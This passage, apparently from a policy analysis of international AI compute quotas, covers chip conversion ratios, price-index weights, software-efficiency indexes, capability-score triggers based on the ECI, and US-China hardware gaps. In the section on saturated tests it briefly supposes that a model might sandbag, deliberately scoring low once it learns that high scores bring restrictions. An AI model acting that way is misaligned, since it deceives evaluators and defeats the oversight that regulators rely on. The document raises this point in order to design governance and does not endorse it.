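Larsen and Dean, who propose capping the share of compute that AI companies spend on capabilities research, use a simpler method that needs no prices or regression. Each company logs how many hours each type of chip runs, multiplies the hours by a conversion ratio for that type, and adds the results to get a total in a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It publishes the ratios with its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

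A cap on research's share of compute is also less sensitive to errors in the ratios between chips than a cap on the total. The ratios cancel out if a company uses the same mix of chips for all its work, but they matter when different work runs on different chips. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 H100s and serves customers with 50,000 GB300s. One GB300 equals 2.5 H100s by speed at 8 bits and 3.8 by TPP, so research takes 29% of the company's compute by the first ratio and 21% by the second. Both exceed the proposed cap of 15%.

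A ratio based on measured work could put the same company well under the cap. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions to find how many AI agents a system can run while each still responds at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) supported 1.4, which makes one GB300 worth 41 H200s. At that ratio, research would take only 2.4% of the company's compute. But the ratio measures how well the chips run agents, so it would be misleading for much of the research, which includes training. An auditor, rather than the company, should therefore choose one ratio for each kind of work in advance.

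Even for one kind of work, the result depends on how busy the system is. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a benchmark result in which a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced about 800 in total but 161 for each user. A conversion ratio therefore has to specify how fast each user must get an answer. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College London, rejects a single ranking because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

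A quota on total compute could still use a small set of measured ratios, such as one for training and one for running agents. In *An Alternative Methodology*, a partial precedent from BLS, Holdway (2001) looked for another way to value improvements in microprocessors. According to Byrne and colleagues, he treated benchmark scores as quantities of computing power and calculated a price per unit.

### Why weights are harder to estimate than a price index

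A price index can be accurate even when the individual coefficients in its model make no sense. In BLS's model for the first two quarters of 2009, the coefficient on a chip's base frequency was about 50. Taken literally, that coefficient means a chip with a 10% higher base frequency would have cost 120 times as much as an otherwise identical chip. The coefficient on turbo frequency, the top speed of a single core, was about −54. The two frequencies tend to rise together, so the errors largely canceled out. The model explained 98% of the variation in prices and estimated a plausible price drop of about 4%.

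A quota body could not ignore such coefficients, because it would use them as weights. AI chips are likely to cause the same trouble, since speed, memory and bandwidth tend to increase together with each new generation. The sample is also small. Epoch AI has both price and sales data for only 24 AI chips, while Byrne and colleagues had between 71 and 173 observations for each pair of years from 2006 on and estimated only one quality coefficient. Many of the AI chip figures are also estimates. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue and reported or estimated prices to work out how many chips of each type the company has sold. A treaty body could improve the data by requiring chipmakers to hand over their sales contracts, but there would still be few kinds of chips to compare.

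Prices also include profit. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk, so falling prices did not come entirely from better technology. Among AI chips, Nvidia's margins would make its products look better than equally good chips that Google buys at close to cost. A dummy variable for each maker would remove most of this difference, but it would use up some of the little data available.

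### How a quota changes the prices

A cap makes the problem worse because it changes the prices that the regression uses. Suppose one chip is worth $40,000 to buyers and another is worth $80,000, so their weights should be 1 and 2, but the quota body mistakenly gives the second chip a weight of 3. If buyers value each unit of quota at $20,000, they subtract $20,000 from what they will pay for the first chip and $60,000 from what they will pay for the second. They offer $20,000 for either chip, so the next regression gives both a weight of 1. Buyers then offer $20,000 for the first chip and $60,000 for the second, and the following regression returns the second chip's weight to 3. That weight alternates between 1 and 3 each year and never settles at 2.

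If owners can trade quota units, the body can correct for this by adding a chip's price to the market price of the units it uses. In both years of the example, that gives the true values of $40,000 and $80,000. Without such a market, the body would have to rely on prices from before the cap or on measured performance.

Makers would also design chips around the weights. Intel's shift from faster clocks to more cores, made with no quota to avoid, shows how much performance can grow in ways that a list of characteristics misses. If speed and memory counted but links did not, makers would focus on improving links. Weights based on benchmarks avoid this only if the results reflect real use. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* notes that they often do not, because companies submit software written specially for the benchmark. Under a quota, companies would want low scores instead of high ones, and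 they could submit slow software for the test and release faster software afterward. Inspectors should therefore write their own test software and use the best result that anyone has achieved on the chip.

States would have similar reasons to interfere. A government whose companies own many chips with large memories would argue for a low weight on memory, and with hundreds of possible regressions, its economists could probably find one that supported a low weight. Outsiders would find the dispute hard to judge, because a small technical choice can have a large effect. When Zhu excluded benchmarks that models might have seen during training, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of 1.6. The parties should agree on the data and on a rule for choosing the regression before anyone knows the results, much as BLS leaves the choice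 of variables to a fixed procedure.

Quality weights based on hardware specifications also leave out software progress, so the parties would need either a separate correction or a unit that includes software.

### Updating weights without changing the limit

New weights can put an owner over the quota even if they have bought no more chips. Suppose that after a year the coefficient on bandwidth in the earlier example rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the coefficient on speed falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Chip B's weight then rises from 2.30 to 3.03, and chip A's falls from 2.83 to 2.46. An owner who had filled a quota of 100,000 units with chip B would now hold 132,000, while one who had filled it with chip A would hold 87,000.

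Statistical offices deal with changing weights by chain-linking. They calculate the change between each pair of consecutive periods with weights that suit those periods, then multiply the changes together. Byrne and colleagues did this when they combined their yearly estimates. A quota body could do the same by valuing each owner's chips at the old and new weights on the day of the update, then multiplying the owner's limit by the ratio of the new value to the old. The owner of chip B would get a limit of 132,000 and the owner of chip A a limit of 87,000, so both would still be exactly at their limits.

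But owners could exploit these links. After the update, the owner of chip B could use its limit of 132,000 to replace its stock with 53,600 of chip A. If the weights later returned to their original values, the link would raise the owner's limit again, to 152,000. The owner would then have 52% more quota than it started with, even though the coefficients were the same as before, a problem economists call chain drift.

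The parties can prevent this by calculating every link from the same fixed list of chips and applying it to all owners. The links then cancel out if the weights return to their old values. However, some owners will be over the limit after each update. If the list contained the original stocks of both owners, the common limit would rise to 109,500, and the owner of chip B would exceed it by 20%. That owner would need a notice period to sell or switch off the excess. This arrangement still seems better than a quota that grows whenever an owner times its purchases well, but the parties would need to replace the list every few years as its chips became obsolete.

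### Revised figures

Statisticians often correct their figures later. In the 2015 abstract of an early version of their paper, Byrne and colleagues estimated that microprocessor prices fell 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, against 8% in the official index. The Federal Reserve had based its own price series on early estimates from the same project, and the series no longer matched those estimates once Byrne and colleagues revised them. BLS later added a correction to its microprocessor model for a small bias from converting changes in log prices back into ordinary prices.

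Users of a price index can redo their calculations when it is revised, but revising a quota retroactively would turn a lawful purchase into a violation after the buyer had paid for the chips. Published weights should therefore be final until the next update, with corrections applying only from then on. If a chip enters the market between updates, the body could give it a high provisional weight, so that any correction would normally lower the weight and free up quota.

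This leaves known errors in place for up to a year. A weight that is 20% too low lets an owner hold 25% more chips than intended, which adds about as much effective compute as two and a half months of software progress at a threefold annual rate. The parties should accept errors of that size and save emergency corrections for larger ones, such as when a chip turns out to do several times the work its weight implies.

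## Counting quotas in effective compute or measured capability

Quality weights correct a quota for better chips, but better software still lets developers do more within it. To account for software, the parties could divide the permitted compute by an index of software efficiency, or change allocations whenever AI models reach an agreed level of measured capability. Statisticians would then make many of the adjustments that negotiators would otherwise have to work out.

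### Dividing by a software index

Let E be the effective compute that the parties want to permit, and let the software index S equal 1 on the day of signing. Then:

**permitted compute = E / S**

If developers a year later need only a third of the compute for the same result, S is 3. The table applies the formula to a limit on training runs and a limit on chips:

| | At signing (S = 1) | After a year, if S = 3 | After a year, if S = 10 |
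|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Stock of H100-equivalents | 300,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |

The permitted effective compute is the same in every column. A schedule of falling quotas based on a forecast has the same effect if the forecast is right, but forecast errors compound over time. An index avoids this because it follows what developers have achieved.

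An index is always somewhat out of date, though. If statisticians need six months to compile it, the quota permits 1.7 times the intended effective compute at threefold yearly progress and 3.2 times at tenfold. The parties could forecast progress over just those six months. If they forecast 5.5-fold yearly progress and the true rate was between 3- and 10-fold, the quota would be off by a factor of no more than 1.4.

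Measuring S is harder, because published estimates of software progress run from about 2- to 60-fold a year. A treaty body would do better to run its own experiment. Each year its engineers could train a model to the same test score with the best methods they know, and compare the compute used with the previous year's. If training takes 10^22 FLOP in the first year and 2 × 10^21 in the second, S is 5. They should repeat the experiment at several scales, because some methods save more compute in larger runs.

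### Adjusting allocations to measured capability

The alternative is to test the models. Lifland and colleagues proposed a version of this for the United States in August 2026. The government would learn to measure frontier models well, then use the measurements to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and to published safety work. They suggest a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), ideally with some private benchmarks that developers can't prepare for. Outside evaluators could also test models that companies use only internally.

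Small adjustments to the quotas would have large effects. If a company must use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety, raising the customer minimum to 72.5% would halve the compute it can use to make its models more capable, from 5% of the total to 2.5%.

A capability score also reflects gains that a software index might miss, such as those from longer reasoning or later stages of training. The parties don't have to work out what caused a gain before they respond to it.

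### How the ECI works

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

**score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)**

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit better scores 88% and a model one unit worse scores 12%. When the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.

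A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models scored on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so the method can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never scored on the same benchmark.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. It scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate.

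According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The record in November 2026 was 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set on its release (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. The trend line was at about 168 when Fable 5.2 came out, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it.

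### How uncertain the scores are

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the ECI score of Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, ran from 159 to 166, or about three points either side of the score. If developers' training compute grows fivefold a year and their software improves 3- to 10-fold, their effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold while the ECI rises 14 points. Three points then correspond to a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3 in effective compute. Parties with a tolerance of 2 could not rely on the ECI to decide when to reset the quota, but parties with a tolerance of 10 probably could.

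Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and new results can shift older models' scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reported a score of 166 for Astra in September. By November, Astra's score was 169, so a trigger set at 168 would have gone off without anyone releasing a better model.

Between those dates, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a technical choice that matters more as models improve. The S-shaped curve never quite reaches 100%, so a statistician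 has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones, and the result depends on how much lower they are.

The intervals also don't account for the choice of benchmarks. Under the new method, Epoch AI gives Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra five points behind Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index, which combines different tests. Both rankings can be right about the skills they measure, so negotiators who named one index in a treaty would in effect be choosing which skills count.

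### A safety share tied to a score of 205

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November 2026 forum post by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), calls for AI companies to commit to spending a quarter of their compute on safety by the time models reach that score, and more as capability rises further. This would be far from enough, ptd writes, but companies might accept it, and it could set a precedent for stricter rules.

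The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing the damage done by two disasters. The post puts the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The best public model at the time of the theft had an ECI score of 169. If danger doubles with every five points, an AI disaster as costly as the nuclear one becomes possible after about seven or eight doublings, at a score between 203 and 208.

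The post describes this calculation as heavily simplified. It assumes that danger doubles whenever the length of task a model can complete doubles, for which there is little evidence. If danger doubled only every ten points, the same calculation would give 238 to 248, well above 210. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model cited in the post, 210 is the score at which AI is expected to outperform top human experts.

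At 14 points a year, models would rise from 174 to 205 by early 2029, and at twice that pace by the end of 2027. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a good argument for not waiting. It models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers risk later, so in the baseline case the company should do more of it early. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers for early safety work lowers the chance to 51%. In the model, the company loses little by committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

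That exception would give companies a reason to label capability research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than count capability research as harmless. Lifland and colleagues would have auditors check only that a company has published the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. This avoids much of the problem, because a company gains less from disguised capability research if its rivals can read it.

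### Scores arrive after training

MIRI would ideally limit capability itself. Its draft treaty limits FLOP instead because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when a dangerous model may already be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate the FLOP before the run begins, and inspectors can check the estimate by monitoring the chips.

This objection is decisive against using capability as the only limit. It is much weaker against using existing models' scores to set the compute limit for the next ones, because that limit would still apply before training.

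The parties would need a safety margin because capability rises in jumps. Among the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data to August 2026, the largest jump was six points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1. Adding three points for measurement error gives a margin of nine. To act before any model reached 205, the parties would therefore have to set the trigger at 196. On the current trend, models would reach 196 about eight months before they reached 205.

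Measuring capability would not replace inspections either. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies can evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors. Models trained on that compute would not be submitted for testing.

### Saturated tests and deliberate low scores

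According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so none of these tests can measure much further progress.

The ECI addresses this by adding harder tests and linking them to the old ones. But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models do well on them at first. The index's estimates are least certain at the frontier, where a trigger would apply.

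If a treaty based quotas on measured capability, each new test would change someone's quota. In September, OpenAI's Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index. If a high score led to a smaller allocation, OpenAI would want the measure to include more software tests, and its rivals would want more mathematics tests.

Epoch AI warns that some developers train for particular benchmarks to raise their scores. A capability-linked quota would reward low scores instead, as benchmark-based weights would for chips. Keeping tests private prevents developers from training on the answers, but they could still deliberately score low. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of software connecting it to the test but only 62.7% with another. A developer who wanted a low score could submit the weaker setup and keep the stronger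 one for its own use. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

As with chips, evaluators can count the best result anyone has obtained. This works well for public models, since thousands of customers will try to get the most out of them. For a model a company uses only internally, evaluators would need their own access, including permission to train the model further on the kind of task they are testing.

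Even an honestly measured score is only a proxy for the danger that worries the parties. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Secret methods and averages

A software index has to include the best methods in use, but leading companies keep those secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR had inside access, but Anthropic redacted parts of the report. A forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), adds that METR could share almost none of the data behind its chart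 of Anthropic's progress. Readers therefore have to take the estimate largely on trust, as other governments would under a treaty.

Anthropic and OpenAI also keep private versions of the ECI. Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones (*Epoch AI*, online reference page). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers OpenAI's version. A treaty body could not simply average the scores from these different versions.

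Even a good average would not fit individual developers. Suppose that since signing, developer A's software has become ten times as efficient and developer B's twice as efficient. If each started with 100,000 chips, a common index using the geometric mean of these gains, about 4.5, would cut both to about 22,400. A would then have the equivalent of about 224,000 chips at the original efficiency and B only about 45,000, although the parties meant each to have 100,000. Separate indexes would fix this by allowing A 10,000 chips and B 50,000.

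### The ratchet effect

Separate indexes give developers a reason to hide their progress. Soviet factory managers had the same incentive. A manager who exceeded one year's target usually got a higher one the next year, so sensible managers produced slightly more than the plan required and concealed their spare capacity. Economists call this the ratchet effect because targets rise easily and rarely fall.

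A developer whose quota shrinks as its software improves is in the same position. If it finds a method that triples its efficiency and reports it, the next update cuts its quota by two-thirds, and its effective compute returns to its previous level. Hiding the method would let it keep three times the effective compute for as long as the secret lasts.

A common index weakens this incentive, because one developer's discovery has only a small effect on the average. The table shows what happens when one party reports a threefold gain that nobody else shares. All parties start equal, and the common index is a geometric mean:

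| Index | Discoverer's quota | Discoverer's effective compute | Each other party's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index for each party | 0.33× | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Common index, ten parties | 0.90× | 2.7× | 0.90× |
| Common index, two parties | 0.58× | 1.7× | 0.58× |

With ten parties, hiding the discovery would raise the discoverer's effective compute from 2.7 to 3 times its original level, which may not be worth the risk of getting caught. With two parties, the increase would be from 1.7 to 3 times. Encouraging honesty in this way makes the quota less accurate, since the discoverer ends up well above the level that the parties agreed on. That is a serious flaw in a ceiling on capability, where the most efficient developer is the main concern.

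The parties could go further and calculate each party's index only from the progress of the others, as regulators sometimes do when they set one utility's prices from the costs of similar companies. A party's reported gains would then not reduce its own quota. With only two parties, however, each would gain by exaggerating its progress, because every improvement it reported would shrink the other's quota.

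As another remedy, utility regulators fix prices for several years so that a company keeps its savings for a while. This would help little with compute quotas, because at threefold annual progress, the effective compute allowed by an unchanged quota grows at least 27-fold in three years.

The ratchet would slow progress, which some parties may welcome, because a developer who can't keep the benefit of better software has less reason to look for it. But this applies only to gains that inspectors can detect. Developers still benefit from gains they can hide, so the rule encourages secret research and discourages publication, which is how outsiders learn about new methods.

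### When an index replaces negotiation

An adjusted unit can let the parties negotiate less often if they fix the data and method in advance, no single party can change the index much, and their tolerance is wide compared with the index's error. A common index for a dozen or more developers, based on experiments at a neutral laboratory, comes closest to meeting these conditions. It suits a quota meant to set a pace better than one meant as a strict ceiling, because individual developers will be above or below the average.

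Two rival states that keep their software secret would probably argue over the index instead of the number of chips. A government that would have argued for 100,000 chips rather than 30,000 will argue just as hard for an index of 3 rather than 10, and published estimates support both values.

The parties can limit the stakes of that dispute by agreeing that the index will rise between 3-fold and 10-fold a year, with a default of 5.5-fold if they can't agree on a measurement. Neither side could then gain or lose more than a factor of about 1.8 in a year by blocking or winning the argument. They could also assume 10-fold progress for any party that refuses to open its laboratories. A party whose software was improving more slowly than that would then have a reason to let inspectors in, although one that was improving faster would still prefer to keep them out.

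## Applying one unit to states with unequal chips and software

Rival governments with identical quotas could still end up with very different AI, because one has better chips or gets more out of each chip. The United States and China are the obvious example, and any unit they chose would favor one of them over the other.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI compared its strongest model of 2026 with Nvidia's B300, a slightly slower version of the chip in the GB300:

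| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 4 bits, trillion operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75× |
| TPP | 8,000 | 54,000 | 6.75× |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 | 2× |
| Link speed per chip, terabytes per second | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9× |
| Chips sharing the fastest links | 8,192 | 72 | – |
| Price (Epoch AI's rough estimate) | $20,000 | $40,000 | – |

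Part of the gap in arithmetic comes from the number format. At 8 bits, the Ascend performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and the GB300 performs 5,000 trillion, so Nvidia's advantage is only fivefold. At these prices, the two chips in the table offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but Nvidia's offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, but the comparison of link speeds makes its network look better than it is. Any chip in Nvidia's 72-chip system can send data to any other at full speed, whereas Huawei's figure is the rate at which a chip can put data into a shared network, which may be congested further along.

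Huawei's systems also need more electricity for the same performance. Its CloudMatrix system, with 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips, draws four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100s, and a B200, the chip in the GB200, is worth about 2.5. CloudMatrix therefore has 1.6 times the Nvidia system's rated performance and needs about 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent.

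Chip ratings don't account for how well the chips' software works. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, so Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much compute. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Chinese stockpiles of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

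### Measuring the gap from outside

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the size of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on the buildings, calculated how much heat those could remove, and inferred how much power the servers could use. They left out one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four others could support 286 megawatts, and signs such as water vapor and moving fans suggested three were running.

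The estimate of which chips were inside Horinger is based on what Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger thus has about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, or between 3% and 12% when only the uncertainty about Horinger is included.

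Horinger has only 7% of Colossus 2's rated performance, but the percentage would be much higher if measured in chips or power. Horinger's running buildings use 170 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Combined with the power figures for CloudMatrix, this implies about 2 kilowatts for each of Nvidia's chips. If Colossus 2 contained only chips worth 2.5 H100s, it would have about 450,000 of them and use 900 megawatts. Horinger would then have 25% as many chips and use 19% as much power.

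Estimates for whole countries rely on trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines customs records with domestic production and finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or seven to one. Customs records work well because makers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that China has about 18% of the chips by number. The older dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives shares of 75% and 15%, or five to one.

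Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, starts from the higher ratio of nine to one and estimates its effect on research speed. Because several American companies share the US total, a leading US laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that the US laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) if both had equally capable AI.

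Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Chinese companies will rent foreign compute worth about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Epoch AI's figures suggest that China itself had compute worth about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a third of it from smuggled chips. If the rented million counted as Chinese, a nine-to-one ratio of US to Chinese compute would fall to six to one, with the US total unchanged. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much compute Chinese AI services and training need, and arrives at 558,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending mostly on how much of the time the chips are busy.

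### The same quota in three units

Suppose state A uses Nvidia B200s, state B uses Ascend 910Cs, and both can get as many as their quotas allow. The table gives the compute each could own, in H100-equivalents. The last column assumes that B's chips double in performance without using more power, while A's stay the same:

| Quota for each state | A's compute | B's compute | Ratio | Ratio after B's chips improve |
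|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 250,000 | 76,000 | 3.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 200 megawatts | 250,000 | 101,000 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 billion TPP | 250,000 | 250,000 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A does best when the quota counts chips, and B does best when it counts TPP. To use its whole TPP quota, however, B needs 330,000 chips and about 500 megawatts. The electricity would be easy to find in China, which added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The chips would be harder to find, since 330,000 is more than a third of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* also describes China in general as short of silicon but not power. A quota in megawatts would therefore restrict the input that China has plenty of.

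Equal TPP could even put B ahead. With the newer chips, B could own 6.75 Ascend 950DTs for each of A's B300s, giving it 3.4 times A's total memory bandwidth. If A had GB300s instead, B would have 1.5 times A's total 8-bit speed. B's weaker software would offset some or perhaps all of that advantage.

When B's chips improve, B can gain compute under the chip and megawatt quotas, but under the TPP quota it only saves electricity and space. It gains under the megawatt quota only if performance rises faster than power use. Huawei plans to double performance in each of its next two chip generations, and Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from putting more silicon in each package. If power use also doubled, B would gain under the chip quota but not under the megawatt quota.

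Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expects the gap in rated speed per chip between Nvidia and Huawei to grow from about 7-fold to about 17.5-fold within a year. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a lower rating than its 910C because Huawei made the pieces of silicon smaller, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. If states were allowed equal numbers of chips, their computing power would therefore become more unequal for some time before it became less so.

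### The gap in software

Leading US models are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Dan Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Chan told Congress in April that the gap was several months or more. Effective compute at the frontier grows 15- to 50-fold a year, so a lag of six to nine months means a gap of roughly 4- to 19-fold. Parrack's 3.5-fold difference in compute between leading laboratories explains part of this. The rest, a factor of 1.1 to 5.4, would be better software. This estimate is crude because the 3.5 covers all the laboratories' compute, not only what they use for training.

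If A's software is twice as efficient, its advantage in the example rises to 6.6 to 1 under the quota in chips, 5 to 1 under the quota in megawatts and 2 to 1 under the TPP quota, so equal TPP no longer means equal capability.

Such an advantage is hard to keep. Chinese laboratories have had to work on efficiency because they lack compute, and they publish much of what they find. Chan's examples include DeepSeek's method for reducing the compute needed for attention, the step in which a transformer relates the tokens in a text to one another. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, has adopted the method, and American developers can read about it. Distillation mostly helps the side that is behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented campaigns to distill their models, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was responsible. Chan thinks distillation can't fully explain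 China's progress, since Chinese researchers have also made advances of their own.

Open-weight models spread capability furthest, because a state that downloads one benefits from its training without using its own training quota. Most of the strong ones are Chinese, so for now they help third countries and American companies more than they help China compete with the leading US laboratories.

While B stays a fixed time behind, the software gap is a constant factor. But Parrack warns that China could close much of the US lead overnight by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets, and no review schedule could keep up with that.

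*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer can get more from its compute. Suppose state A may train with up to 9 × 10^26 FLOP and state B with up to 10^26 FLOP, and a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only A can reach it. After a threefold efficiency gain that both share, B can reach it too, and A can build models that would previously have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

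B can thus eventually do whatever A could do at first. Making up a ninefold difference takes two years if progress is threefold a year, and about 11 months if it is tenfold. The delay lets reviewers test A's models to learn what B will soon be able to build, and lower both limits before B builds it. This depends on A telling reviewers what it finds, and Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the largest developers should share such information for this reason.

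### Bargaining over the unit and the date

Negotiators will know this arithmetic. Under equal quotas, the United States would prefer to count chips, with megawatts as its second choice, and China would prefer to count TPP. If they settled on H100-equivalents, the United States would favor Cottier and Bye's rating of 2.5 for a B300 over the TPP rating of 3.4, because it could own 36% more B300s.

The United States would also want memory to count. One B300 equals 6.75 Ascend 950DTs by TPP, 2 by memory bandwidth, and 3.7 if the two measures have equal weight. The more the unit depends on bandwidth, the fewer Ascends China may own for each B300 in America. Both governments could defend their choice on technical grounds, because the best measure differs between training and running models.

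Changing the unit later would reopen the argument over how much computing power each state is allowed. Suppose A and B each have a quota of 100,000 chips and want to switch to a common limit in total processing performance (TPP). Setting the limit at the rated performance of A's chips would more than triple B's allowance, while setting it at the rated performance of B's chips would force A to switch off 70% of its chips. Only separate limits, each converted from the state's old quota, would keep both allowances the same.

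The timing of reviews also matters. If the gap between the best American and Chinese chips grows from 7-fold to 17.5-fold in a year, a quota that allows both countries the same number of chips shifts in America's favor by a factor of up to 2.6, though less while older chips remain in use. China would ask for an early review, and the United States would look for reasons to postpone it. Once Huawei was catching up, they would swap positions. Fixed dates help because neither side can choose when a review happens.

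The two countries would also have reason to dispute the date for measuring existing stocks. If together they own 20 million H100-equivalents, a US-to-China ratio of five to one gives China 3.3 million, and nine to one gives it 2 million. The difference is larger than Huawei's entire output for 2026. China would want smuggled chips to count toward its share, and the United States would object to rewarding smuggling.

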